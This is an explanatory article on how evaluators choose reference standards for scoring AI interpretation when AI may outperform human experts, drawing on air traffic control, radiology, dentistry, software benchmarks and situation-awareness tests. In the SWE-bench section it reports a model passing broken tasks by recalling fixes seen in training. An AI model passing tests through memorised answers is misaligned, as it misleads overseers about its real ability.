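# Reference standards for judging how accurately AI interprets a situation when human judgement may be surpassed

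## What is scored when an AI interprets a situation

Evaluators need a reference standard, a set of answers they treat as correct, to judge how accurately an artificial intelligence (AI) system has interpreted a situation. These answers have usually come from human experts, such as radiologists for X-rays and air traffic controllers for radar displays. This works while the experts are clearly the better judges. If the AI may be better, a disagreement with the experts no longer shows that the AI is wrong, and evaluators need another way to tell the AI's errors from the experts' errors.

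An interpretation of a situation is what a human or machine observer takes to be present, what the observer takes it to mean, and what the observer expects to happen next. This division is called situation awareness (SA) in human factors research, which studies how people perform when they work with machines and procedures. The engineer Mica Endsley defined SA in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on people and AI systems that work together, numbers the parts of her definition as level 1 (perceiving the elements of the environment), level 2 (comprehending their meaning), and level 3 (projecting their status in the near future).

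### Two aircraft on crossing routes

*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the levels with an example from en-route air traffic control, the handling of aircraft between airports. A controller notices two aircraft at the same altitude (level 1), realises that their routes cross (level 2), and anticipates when and where they will come too close (level 3).

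Suppose both aircraft fly at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute, on routes that cross at a right angle. One is 35 nautical miles from the crossing point and the other is 36, so they are now about 50 nautical miles apart. In four minutes, each will have flown 32 nautical miles, leaving them 3 and 4 nautical miles short of the crossing point and exactly 5 from each other. Less than half a minute later, they will be less than one nautical mile apart.

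CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, an article from the European Commission's research information service, describes a conflict as two aircraft on track to come too close, usually within five nautical miles. The minimum varies. For en-route radar control in the United States, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the aviation regulator's rules for controllers, sets 5 miles below flight level 600 (about 60,000 feet), 10 miles at or above that level, and 3 miles in certain defined areas at lower levels. Whether two aircraft passing four miles apart at the same altitude break the rule therefore depends on the airspace. An observer could get every position right and still misread the situation by applying the wrong minimum.

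Artificial situation awareness is the same three functions carried out by a machine. In the system that Samardžić and colleagues describe, a machine learning component takes in the position, heading, altitude, speed and vertical rate of every aircraft, and puts out the predicted minimum distance for each pair and the time until the pair reaches it. A further component filters out pairs of no interest to a controller, such as two aircraft that will pass 25 nautical miles apart. None of this implies that the machine is conscious. The National Academies add that caution even to the phrase "AI self-awareness", by which they mean only a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, and Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, likewise treat awareness as a functional capacity that researchers can measure. (Writers on language models also use "situational awareness" for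 a model's knowledge of itself and its own circumstances, which is not meant here.)

If the AI predicts a conflict and the controller predicts none, the disagreement can have several explanations. The controller may have misread an altitude label, so that an error of perception led to a wrong projection. She may have read every label correctly but assumed, from long habit, that flights on this route turn off before the crossing. Samardžić and colleagues name such preconceptions as a source of level 2 errors, though they acknowledge that preconceptions also help controllers build a mental model. Or she may remember a radio call in which one pilot accepted a descent, and the AI is wrong because it never received that call. The National Academies' committee expected mismatches of this kind, since people and AI systems take in information through very different sensors and sources.

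A score on the yes-or-no answer "conflict" does not distinguish between these stories. According to Samardžić and colleagues, each level is necessary for the next but not sufficient. That is a reasonable description of how controllers work, but it is unsafe as a rule for scoring because a correct projection does not prove that the perception beneath it was correct. An observer who misreads both altitudes by the same thousand feet will still predict the conflict at the right time and over the right spot. To measure how well an AI interprets the traffic, and not only how often its alarms come true, evaluators have to score each level separately against its own correct answer.

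The evaluators could get those correct answers by asking five more controllers, by checking the recorded altitudes and cleared routes, or by waiting four minutes and measuring the distance between the aircraft. The last method works only if nobody turns either aircraft in the meantime. These methods can give different answers about the same two aircraft.

### Ground truth and the reference standard

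Ground truth is what is actually the case, whether or not anyone knows it. In the example, it is the two aircraft's actual positions and altitudes, and how close they come to each other. Even a good reference standard, such as a radar recording for altitude, may differ from ground truth. The FAA forbids en-route controllers to rely on a displayed altitude for separation when the aircraft's position symbol has fallen too far behind its radar target.

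Many writers use "ground truth" and "reference standard" interchangeably. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a 2026 article on AI for diagnosing endometriosis, describes ground truth as the reference standard behind the labels on a model's training data, and adds that a model trained on one radiologist's labels may only reproduce that radiologist's opinion. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to stop using "ground truth". They explain that the term comes from meteorology, where it meant information observed directly on the ground instead of by remote sensing. In machine learning it typically means a human expert's label, which may be uncertain, although the term suggests that the absolute truth is known. Their checklist also asks authors to explain how they obtained their reference standard, why they chose it over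 the alternatives, and how much their annotators varied.

The distinction also affects scores. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical AI, describes how errors in the reference standard can make a model look less accurate than it is, and how a model can look accurate because it reproduces an old clinical bias. In the example of the two aircraft, if a panel of controllers supplies the reference standard and overlooks the conflict, an AI that predicts the conflict is scored as raising a false alarm, while an AI that also overlooks it is scored as correct.

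### Human, system and outcome references

Human-referenced evaluation scores an AI by how closely it matches people's judgement or performance. These people might be a panel of controllers who review a radar recording, or controllers who answer freeze probes, which are questions about the current situation asked while a simulation is paused and its displays are hidden.

Outcome-referenced evaluation scores an interpretation against later events or an independent physical measurement. For the aircraft, this would be the distance between them after the four minutes. Medicine uses a wider range of measures. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a 2020 primer, lists tissue examination, follow-up examinations and clinical outcomes such as the time until a tumour returns.

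System-referenced evaluation scores an AI against a standard drawn from a technical system, which can be either the system the AI monitors or the AI itself. If it is the monitored system, the standard consists of the recorded altitudes and routes of the aircraft, together with written requirements such as the separation minimum. If it is the AI, evaluators might check whether its prediction agrees with the one it made a minute earlier, or let it rate its own performance. Only the state of the monitored system can be independent of the AI, and it loses that independence if the AI's own output feeds the record.

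The ambiguity is easy to miss because both versions sound more objective than asking experts. Samardžić and colleagues contrast expert opinion on a machine's SA with what they call a more objective approach, a framework that uses defined conditions to evaluate a system's level of awareness and its ability to assess its own performance. The defined conditions may well be objective, but the self-assessment needs to be checked from outside. If an AI attaches 90 per cent confidence to its conflict warnings, that figure is accurate only if about nine in ten such warnings are correct, which the AI's own report cannot establish. Accepting the figure anyway would be circular validation, which means testing a system against a reference standard that depends on the system or on the same source as the system.

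### Agreeing with experts, matching them and surpassing them

Readers often confuse three claims that evaluators make about AI: that it agrees with experts, that it is as accurate as they are, and that it is more accurate than they are. Agreement is the easiest to establish, and it implies neither of the other two.

Suppose a controller judges 100 pairs of aircraft, "conflict" or "no conflict", and gets 90 right. An AI judges the same pairs and gives the controller's answer on 90 of them. If the ten disagreements fall on the controller's ten mistakes, the AI is right every time. If they all fall on pairs that the controller judged correctly, the AI has repeated her ten mistakes and added ten of its own, and it is right on 80. The agreement score is 90 per cent in both cases. In general, for yes-or-no answers,

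AI accuracy = *a* + *g* − 1 + 2*x*

where *a* is the controller's accuracy, *g* is the rate of agreement, and *x* is the share of all pairs on which the two disagree and the controller is wrong. A count of agreements supplies *g*. It says nothing about *a* or *x*, and to find those the evaluators need a standard other than the controller.

Dentistry shows how far human readings can differ from the actual presence of disease. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for this disease, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of the studies, the answers treated as correct came from people who had read the same image as the AI, and in one more the source could not be determined. When such a study reports sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test flags,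 it measures P(*M* = 1 | *H* = 1), the probability that the model reports disease given that the human reader did. The titles and abstracts describe P(*M* = 1 | *D* = 1), the probability that the model reports disease given that the patient has it. These probabilities are equal only if the reader finds every case, but in a study of human cadaver jaws, readers of a single digital radiograph found 27 per cent of the cases that tissue examination confirmed.

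Alkhattab and Bokhary then work out what a reported figure would mean if a model did no more than reproduce its human labels. Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity (the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone) of 0.98, both measured against a reader who catches 27 per cent of true cases. It flags 0.90 of the cases that the reader caught, and it flags the cases that the reader missed only at its false-alarm rate of 0.02:

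0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

A model that agrees with its reader 90 per cent of the time about diseased teeth would thus find about a quarter of the disease. The two researchers offer this as a scenario, not a correction to anyone's results. A real model might detect signs that readers miss, or it might miss the same signs as readers more often than the formula assumes. A study that uses only the readers' labels cannot show which.

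Alkhattab and Bokhary also report two evaluations of one commercial family of AI products. The AI's sensitivity was 92.3 per cent when judged against two people's readings of the same radiographs. It was 47.9 per cent when judged against a separate three-dimensional scan, which two specialists read without knowing the other results. Clinicians did better against that same scan, at 65.3 per cent. The two evaluations covered different patients and differed in design and size (60 teeth in one, 339 in the other), so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the change of reference standard. The comparison with clinicians is more useful, and it was possible only because the scan was independent of both the AI and the clinicians. The scan could still be wrong, since scans of this type found 89 per cent of the confirmed cases in the cadaver jaws. Alkhattab and Bokhary therefore treat a reference standard's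 independence and its accuracy as separate properties.

Equal accuracy does not imply agreement. If the controller and the AI each get 90 of 100 pairs right and never make a mistake on the same pair, they disagree on 20 pairs. Evaluators who claim equality also have to decide beforehand how small a difference they will count as none, because a small test can miss a real difference.

A claim that an AI surpasses experts needs the strongest reference standard. Tomislav Radišić, who coordinated the project behind the air traffic system, told CORDIS that the system reacted to outputs of automated tools that did not reflect reality, and that human controllers were sometimes unable to. He is claiming that the system was more accurate than the controllers in those cases, and this claim is only as reliable as the project's knowledge of the real situation. The controllers' answers could not have provided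 that knowledge. When experts are the reference standard, they score 100 per cent by definition, the AI can at best match them, and every conflict that only the AI detects counts against it.

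## Human judgement as the standard

### How expert answers become an answer key

The easiest reference standard to obtain is one expert's answer to each question, especially if that answer is already on file. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes the options for the developer of a cancer-detection model. A biopsy would confirm each label, but most patients never have one. The developer can instead use the diagnosis a physician entered in the health record, or recruit a panel of experts and use their average or majority opinion.

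A majority vote removes mistakes only if the experts make different ones. Suppose three air traffic controllers each judge 90 per cent of aircraft pairs correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right on 97.2 per cent of pairs (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If they all misjudge the same pairs, perhaps because they trained together, the majority is right on 90 per cent, the same as each controller. The finished answer key also doesn't show whether a vote was unanimous or close.

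When experts give conflicting answers, evaluators often turn to adjudication, a further review that decides which answer enters the key. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people independently labelled the work of AI agents on three yes-or-no questions. They found it hardest to agree on whether an agent had complied with a written policy. Their agreement on this question rose from 65.0 to 74.2 per cent between rounds, but Cohen's kappa stayed at 0.306. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

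κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if the two annotators had answered at random but each said "compliant" as often as they actually did. Both annotators had begun to say "compliant" more often, and the published figures imply that chance alone would now produce about 63 per cent agreement. The project then adjudicated the conflicts, recorded a justification for each decision and kept the original labels.

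That record matters because an adjudicated key has a definite answer to every question, even those on which the experts disagreed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicator's label is one more expert opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

The choice of reference standard can change a study's conclusion. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) examined whether AI assistance helped adolescents without medical training label medical data. The assistance significantly improved their accuracy when measured against the data set's original labels, but this benefit depended strongly on whether the standard was those labels or an independent radiologist's. The comparison could not show which set of labels was more accurate.

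### The score of an AI that is better than the experts

From here on, let *a* be the accuracy of the AI and *r* the accuracy of the experts' answer key. On a yes-or-no question, the AI agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, these two cases have probabilities *ar* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). Usually they are not independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. Let *c* be the covariance of being correct, which is the amount by which the probability that both are right exceeds *ar*. With *a* and *r* fixed, the probability that both are wrong rises by *c* as well, so

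expected agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + 2*c*

Suppose the key is right on 90 per cent of questions.

| AI | Accuracy *a* | Covariance *c* | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 + 0 + 0 = 0.90 |
| Better than the experts, with independent mistakes | 0.95 | 0 | 0.855 + 0.005 + 0 = 0.86 |
| Exact copy of the experts | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.18 = 1.00 |

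The copy gets the highest score even though it is the least accurate of the three. The second AI could score anywhere from 0.85, if the experts share none of its mistakes, to 0.95, if they share all of them.

An AI can score at most *r* from questions where the key is correct, so anything above *r* must come from repeating the key's mistakes. An AI that scores 0.97 against this key must have repeated at least seven expert errors per 100 questions, and training it to score higher teaches it to repeat more of them.

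If *c* is zero, evaluators who know *r* can work backwards from the score to the AI's accuracy:

*a* = (score + *r* − 1) / (2*r* − 1)

For the second AI, this gives (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.95, as it should. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes a similar correction for answers marked by an automatic judge, whose labels matched human labels on 97.5 per cent of 3,212 samples. The correction assumes that a model's agreement with the judge is unrelated to whether the judge is right, which is doubtful if the two are similar systems that misread the same answers. It also needs a value for *r*, and experts' error rates are usually unknown, though statisticians can sometimes estimate them from the pattern of disagreements.

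### Scoring disputed and undisputed cases separately

The key's accuracy also varies from question to question. Elangovan and colleagues study keys made up of majority labels. They use the votes to estimate *p*_d, the probability that an expert gives the majority answer. If three of five radiologists report a finding, *p*_d is 0.6. Another expert with the same training can then expect to match the key on 60 of 100 such cases, and has a chance of under two in 100,000 of matching it on 80 or more. That chance is 99 per cent where *p*_d is 0.9, while an expert does no better than someone tossing a coin where *p*_d is 0.5.

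They test this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key for 500 images, and three other radiologists and three AI models took the test. One task was to say whether an image shows a support device. Google's model Gemini 3 looked nearly as good as the human readers only on images where the five who supplied the key disagreed. On the 50 images where the five split three to two, the human readers were right 67 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 62 per cent. On the 345 images with a unanimous key, the figures were 98 and 72 per cent.

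The most striking case in the paper, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), rests on less evidence. The radiologists and Gemini 3 had nearly equal F1 scores overall, at 0.68 and 0.66. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed findings and false ones.) On the 162 unanimous cases the scores were 0.70 and 0.35, but only six of those X-rays (3.7 per cent) showed the condition.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report separate scores for different levels of expert agreement whenever the overall score is below 80 per cent. Each group's results should come with its size, its share of positive cases and the number of experts who answered each question. The 80 per cent threshold is a rule of thumb, and one of the calculations offered for it is wrong. The paper puts a coin-tosser's chance of getting at least 24 of 30 questions right at 2 per cent, but the binomial distribution gives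 less than 0.1 per cent. The advice to report separate scores does not depend on that figure.

Stratifying cases by expert agreement reveals a weak AI, but it is much less useful for identifying one that is better than the experts. On unanimous cases, such an AI can at best match the experts' answer. On disputed cases, the majority is often wrong, so even a perfect AI gets a mediocre score and its advantage looks like random error. Unanimous experts can also be wrong, since every reader of a radiograph will miss disease that the radiograph does not show.

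### Five AI tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019 as it decided whether to adopt five diagnostic AI tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and interviewed the managers, most of whom were also practising radiologists. Each tool came with an impressive score, in most cases an AUC value, where 1 means the tool ranks every positive case above every negative one. The hospital then ran its own pilots, in which its radiologists supplied most of the answers used to judge the tools.

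| Tool | Reported score | Labels behind the reported score | Labels in the hospital's pilot | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines on MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | One of four experts, with revision by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Went forward |
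| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Went forward |
| Breast cancer on a mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | One breast radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or diagnosis at one-year follow-up | One radiologist in most cases; otherwise biopsy or three-month follow-up | Unclear |

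All five tools disappointed in the pilots. The managers first looked for faults in the tools, then began to doubt the labels. When they projected one of their own tumour outlines on a screen, they found patchy areas in it. After a long debate, they realised that each of them would have drawn the tumour differently. A manager working on the bone age tool admitted, "I have no idea how good we are," referring to her fellow experts.

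The pilots showed that the tools often disagreed with the hospital's radiologists, but in most cases they could not show which side was right. For the two breast tools, the hospital's answer key was arguably worse than the developers', because it replaced most of the biopsies or long follow-ups with one radiologist's opinion. Some errors were obvious even without a precise key, such as a tumour outline that included half the patient's scalp.

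Three tools went forward although their accuracy was unsettled. The managers thought their existing measurements of brain tumours were so poor that almost anything would be better. They would use the chest tool only to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, and physicians would still read every image. For this purpose, they also relabelled cardiomegaly from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected who moved up the queue. "Abnormal" in their answer key therefore partly meant "urgent enough to read first".

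Lebovitz and colleagues also found that labels record what experts concluded but not how they reached it. The people who labelled mammograms for one tool had not looked at the patients' earlier images, although the profession regards skipping them as malpractice. Their 2023 article describes a breast cancer tool whose developers asked a panel of radiologists to judge each case from a single mammogram, the same input the AI received. The AI outperformed every radiologist on the panel. (The 2021 paper lists biopsies as the labels for the one mammogram tool among the five, so the two accounts do not quite match.) Such a test can show who reads a single image better, but not whether the AI outperforms a radiologist who has the earlier images, an ultrasound and the patient's history.

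### Interpreting software incidents

An answer key can mark experts wrong if the people who wrote it knew more than the experts taking the test. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) bases its key on 63 real incidents at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. The benchmark has 750 multiple-choice questions about time series, such as error counts or processor load over time. The easiest ask whether a series contains an anomaly. Others ask when the anomaly began or how large it was, and the hardest ask whether anomalies in two series are related and which came first.

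Xie and colleagues made the key by giving an AI model the graphs and the messages that engineers had exchanged while resolving each incident. The model proposed answers, which Xie and colleagues then reviewed. Neither the experts nor the models taking the test saw the messages. The key thus includes what the engineers later learned about the incident, but a mistake in the AI's proposal could survive the review and favour models that make the same mistake.

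GPT-5, the best existing model in the comparison, answered 62.7 per cent of the questions correctly, and a model that Xie and colleagues trained reached 63.9 per cent. Two experts in monitoring software averaged 72.7 per cent, but they answered only a random sample of 188 questions, a quarter of the benchmark. GPT-5 got 58 of those questions wrong, a score of about 69 per cent. It was therefore roughly four points behind the experts on the same questions, compared with ten when its score on the full benchmark is used.

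Xie and colleagues then combine one expert with one model and count a question as correct if either got it right. This combination scores 87.2 per cent, which they call a "new superhuman frontier". But by the same rule, the two experts would score 87.8 per cent without AI, because they were both wrong on only 23 of the 188 questions. Any competent second opinion would bring most of the gain, and a real team would lose some of it because its members have to choose between the answers without knowing which is right.

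Those 23 questions are better evidence that the model can correctly answer questions that experts miss. GPT-5 answered 11 of them correctly, where random guessing would have produced five or six. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed. The experts tended to misread fine details or instructions, while the models lacked domain knowledge or gave inconsistent answers. In terms of the agreement formula, the model's errors overlap only partly with the experts'. The sample is small, and two people are weak evidence about experts in general, but an answer key made only from these two experts' answers would have marked the model wrong on most or all of those 11 questions.

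### Strong models and faulty answer keys

People who write answer keys also make mistakes, and these become easier to find as models improve. Suppose 15 per cent of a test's problems are broken, so that every correct answer to them is marked wrong. A model that solves half of the sound problems fails 57.5 per cent of the test, and only about a quarter of its failures are due to broken problems. A model that solves 95 per cent of the sound problems fails about 19 per cent of the test, and more than three-quarters of its failures are due to broken problems. An evaluator who inspects the second model's failures will soon notice errors in the key.

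This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. The model has to fix a reported fault, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests from the project's own fix. Three engineers had independently reviewed every problem before the set appeared in 2024. Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a good solution that used another name would fail.

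Those 82 problems are 16 per cent of the set. A perfect programmer who had never seen the original fixes would fail many of them, while a model can score well on them if it saw the fixes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, it recalled a detail from a project's release notes: a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention.

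The audit covered only problems that a model had failed, so it could not show how many tests accept a wrong solution, and a re-review limited to failures can only raise the model's score. OpenAI's next audit found both tests that were too strict and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. It covered SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 of the 80 percentage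 points in the best score came from broken tasks.

Programming tests differ from tests of situation interpretation, but they make faulty answer keys easier to study because an auditor can run a rejected solution and see that it works. A radiologist's rejected opinion is harder to check. If three reviewers per problem left this many faults in a key of executable tests, evaluators have little reason to assume that a key of expert opinions contains fewer.

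### Questions that human judgement partly settles

All of these examples assume that a question has an answer that experts can get wrong. One such question is whether two aircraft will come into conflict. People choose the minimum distance between aircraft, but the aircraft's movements then determine the answer, and a controller's judgement is only evidence about it.

Whether a remark was rude depends partly on facts, such as what the speaker said and to whom, and partly on what people in that community regard as rude. Their judgement therefore partly settles the answer. Expert work can also mix facts with conventions. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing a child's X-ray with a medical atlas, and hospitals use different atlases, so two radiologists can report different ages without either having misread the image.

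In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski discusses a comment from GoEmotions, a data set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. Five annotators read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. The project kept any emotion that at least two annotators had chosen, which left only "approval", although three of the five had not chosen it. A language model trained on such consensus labels matched them better than 87 per cent of the annotators did. In Kucharski's view, the model had at best learned the project's rule for combining votes. It could not recover what the writer felt, because that is a fact about one person and readers cannot settle it by voting.

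An AI can beat individuals at this kind of task fairly easily, because an average has less noise than one person's answer. Suppose that people's ratings of how rude a remark was have a standard deviation of one point around the community's average. An AI whose predictions usually fall within half a point of that average will be closer to it than most people are, even if it detected nothing in the remark that they missed. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a comparison in which an AI judge and four people scored the same 168 images. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the human average of 0.53. The same judge scores had a kappa of 0.73 with the majority of the four, higher than the kappa between any two of the people.

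Claims of superhuman social judgement need careful reading. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in average ratings of how appropriate people's behaviour was in 555 everyday scenarios. This is good evidence that the model can predict a group's average verdict, but the title's claim is about individuals. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), on the quality of scientific figures, is more cautious about a similar result. Its AI agent came within one point of the raters' mean 93.4 per cent of the time, while two raters came within one point of each other 71.5 per cent of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities, and that closeness to the mean does not show a superhuman ability to check captions.

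An AI can also be more accurate than the panel that supplies the answer key. With the same one-point scatter, the average of five randomly chosen people typically lies about 0.45 points (1/√5) from the average of the whole community, so an AI that is typically 0.3 points away is closer. The evaluators would need a larger sample to show this, such as 100 people, whose average would typically be off by 0.1 points.

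The community as a whole is harder to surpass. If its present verdict is what makes a remark rude, the community is right by definition and an AI can at best predict that verdict. The AI can still be ahead, but only by knowing something the community does not. For example, people may call a remark rude without knowing that the speaker was repeating the listener's own joke. If an AI takes this into account and calls the remark friendly, evaluators can tell a fresh sample of people about the joke and ask for their judgement. If they also call the remark friendly, the AI was right by the community's own standards before the community was. If they learn everything relevant, think it over and still find the remark rude, the AI could be right only if rudeness does not depend on what anyone finds rude, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

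## Situation-awareness tests and the source of their correct answers

Human factors researchers designed situation-awareness tests to measure how well pilots, nurses and other operators understand what is going on around them. Because the tests assess the operators' judgement, the correct answers must come from another source, so a machine could outscore the operators. In practice, people still supply many of the answers, and how many depends on the test and the type of question.

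### SAGAT: questions while the simulation is frozen

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers first interview experts about the goals of a job, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. They turn the resulting list into questions at the three levels of SA. Then they run a simulation and ask some of the questions as freeze probes, at moments the operator cannot predict. The score is the percentage of correct answers, preferably for each level separately.

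Not every study follows this procedure. In the flight simulator study *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions in six batches, turning to the right during each freeze so they could not see the flight displays. Their score was the total number of correct answers, which hides any difference between the levels.

Descriptions of the answer key also differ. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, advise testers of military systems to ask about facts, in missions constrained enough that the testers know the ground truth. According to Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, researchers compare the operator's answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. Both descriptions can fit the same test. A SAGAT session about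 air traffic could include these questions:

| Question during the freeze | Level | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is this aircraft's altitude? | 1 | The simulator's record |
| Do these two aircraft's routes cross? | 2 | The routes stored in the simulator |
| Which pair of aircraft needs attention first? | 2 | Experts |
| How close will these two aircraft come if nobody intervenes? | 3 | The simulator, run forward |
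| Will this pilot ask to avoid the storm? | 3 | The scenario's script, or experts |

A simulator can provide the correct answers to most perception questions because it generated the displays. Comprehension questions also need a rule for interpreting the recorded values, and sometimes that rule is explicit. *The influence of user interface design on task performance and situation awareness* used a game in which three players repeatedly choose between a hot dog and a lobster. One perception question asked how often another player had chosen the hot dog, which can be checked against the game's record. A comprehension question asked which combination of choices earned the players the most points in total, which can be worked out from the scoring rules.

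Medicine rarely has such complete rules. In *Impact of a shared decision-making mHealth tool on caregivers' team situational awareness*, a trial of an app for teams resuscitating children, a panel of senior emergency physicians, nurses and a statistician adapted the SAGAT questions at all three levels. In a simulated emergency, the scenario's writer can at least decide what is wrong with the patient, so the diagnosis has a correct answer. But if the simulated symptoms fit a second illness equally well, a doctor who names that illness loses a point for a reasonable interpretation. Experts must still judge which problem the team should treat first.

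Experts also influence the score by choosing the questions. An observer gets no credit for noticing something important that the experts didn't ask about. For the same reason, SAGAT works best with scripted events, since the test won't include questions about unexpected ones. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, which describes a military exercise where staff answered SAGAT questions twice a day, notes that the method requires advance knowledge of the events.

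### SPAM: questions during the task

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting, accepts the question when the workload allows, and answers it. Researchers measure how long the operator takes to answer correctly. They assume that someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to look for it, will respond sooner than someone who has to search.

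SPAM takes its correct answers from the same sources as SAGAT, but uses them only to determine which responses count. No source supplies a correct response time, so SPAM can rank operators or displays but cannot show whether any of them is good enough. If two controllers both state an aircraft's altitude correctly, one after two seconds and the other after six, SPAM gives the first a better score, although the second may have been listening to a pilot. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores correlate with workload in some studies. They also mention the objection that operators can postpone questions until a quiet moment, when their SA may be better than usual.

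### Self-ratings, observers and performance

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has no answer key at all. After the task, operators rate their own experience on ten scales, usually from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Three ratings describe the demands on their attention (*D*): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four describe the supply of attention (*S*): arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. The last three describe understanding (*U*): the quantity and quality of the information, and familiarity with the situation. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, give the formula:

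SART score = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

If each letter stands for the sum of its ratings, scores range from −14 to 46. Suppose a controller has misread an altitude and believes that all is well. She rates each demand 2, each kind of supply 5 and each aspect of understanding 6, so her score is 18 − (6 − 20) = 32. A colleague has read everything correctly and is working hard to keep two aircraft apart. He rates each demand 6, each kind of supply 5 and each aspect of understanding 5, so his score is 15 − (18 − 20) = 17, little more than half of hers, although she is the one who has misread the situation.

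Observer ratings replace the operator's opinion with that of a trained expert, who watches the operator and rates a list of behaviours. The expert may know the true state of the simulation, but has to guess what the operator is thinking. For example, a nurse who glances at a monitor may not have taken in the number. Moens and colleagues found that observers' ratings tend to be less reliable for situation awareness than for other non-technical skills.

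Performance measures record results, such as the number of targets hit, rather than what the operator was thinking. These results can be objective and still be a poor measure of SA. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe a SAGAT study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' SA but not their mission results, partly because the pilots had not yet adapted their tactics. Operators can also get good results by luck, or because a routine procedure happens to suit a situation they have misunderstood.

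### How well the tests work on people

Moens and colleagues' 2026 meta-review covers 14 reviews, which include 38 measurement tools and at least 477 original studies. Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM. A test's sensitivity here is the share of studies in which it detected a difference in situation awareness that the researchers expected, for example between two displays. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5 per cent across 152 studies, while SPAM's was 64 per cent. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes, enough participants and a separate analysis by level or question, its sensitivity was 94 per cent.

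These figures favour SAGAT, with some reservations. Endsley evaluated a method she had invented, and larger samples would make almost any test more sensitive. The calculation also uses the researchers' expectations as its reference standard. If a new display did not help anyone, a test that correctly found no difference would count as insensitive.

For evaluating AI, a more important limitation is that a test's sensitivity is little evidence that its answer key is accurate. Suppose two of 20 key answers are wrong, and operators with either display usually give the true answer to those questions. Both groups usually lose those two points, so the difference between the displays remains. But an AI that shares the experts' misconception would gain them, so a test that compares displays reliably may still be unfair when it compares people with a machine.

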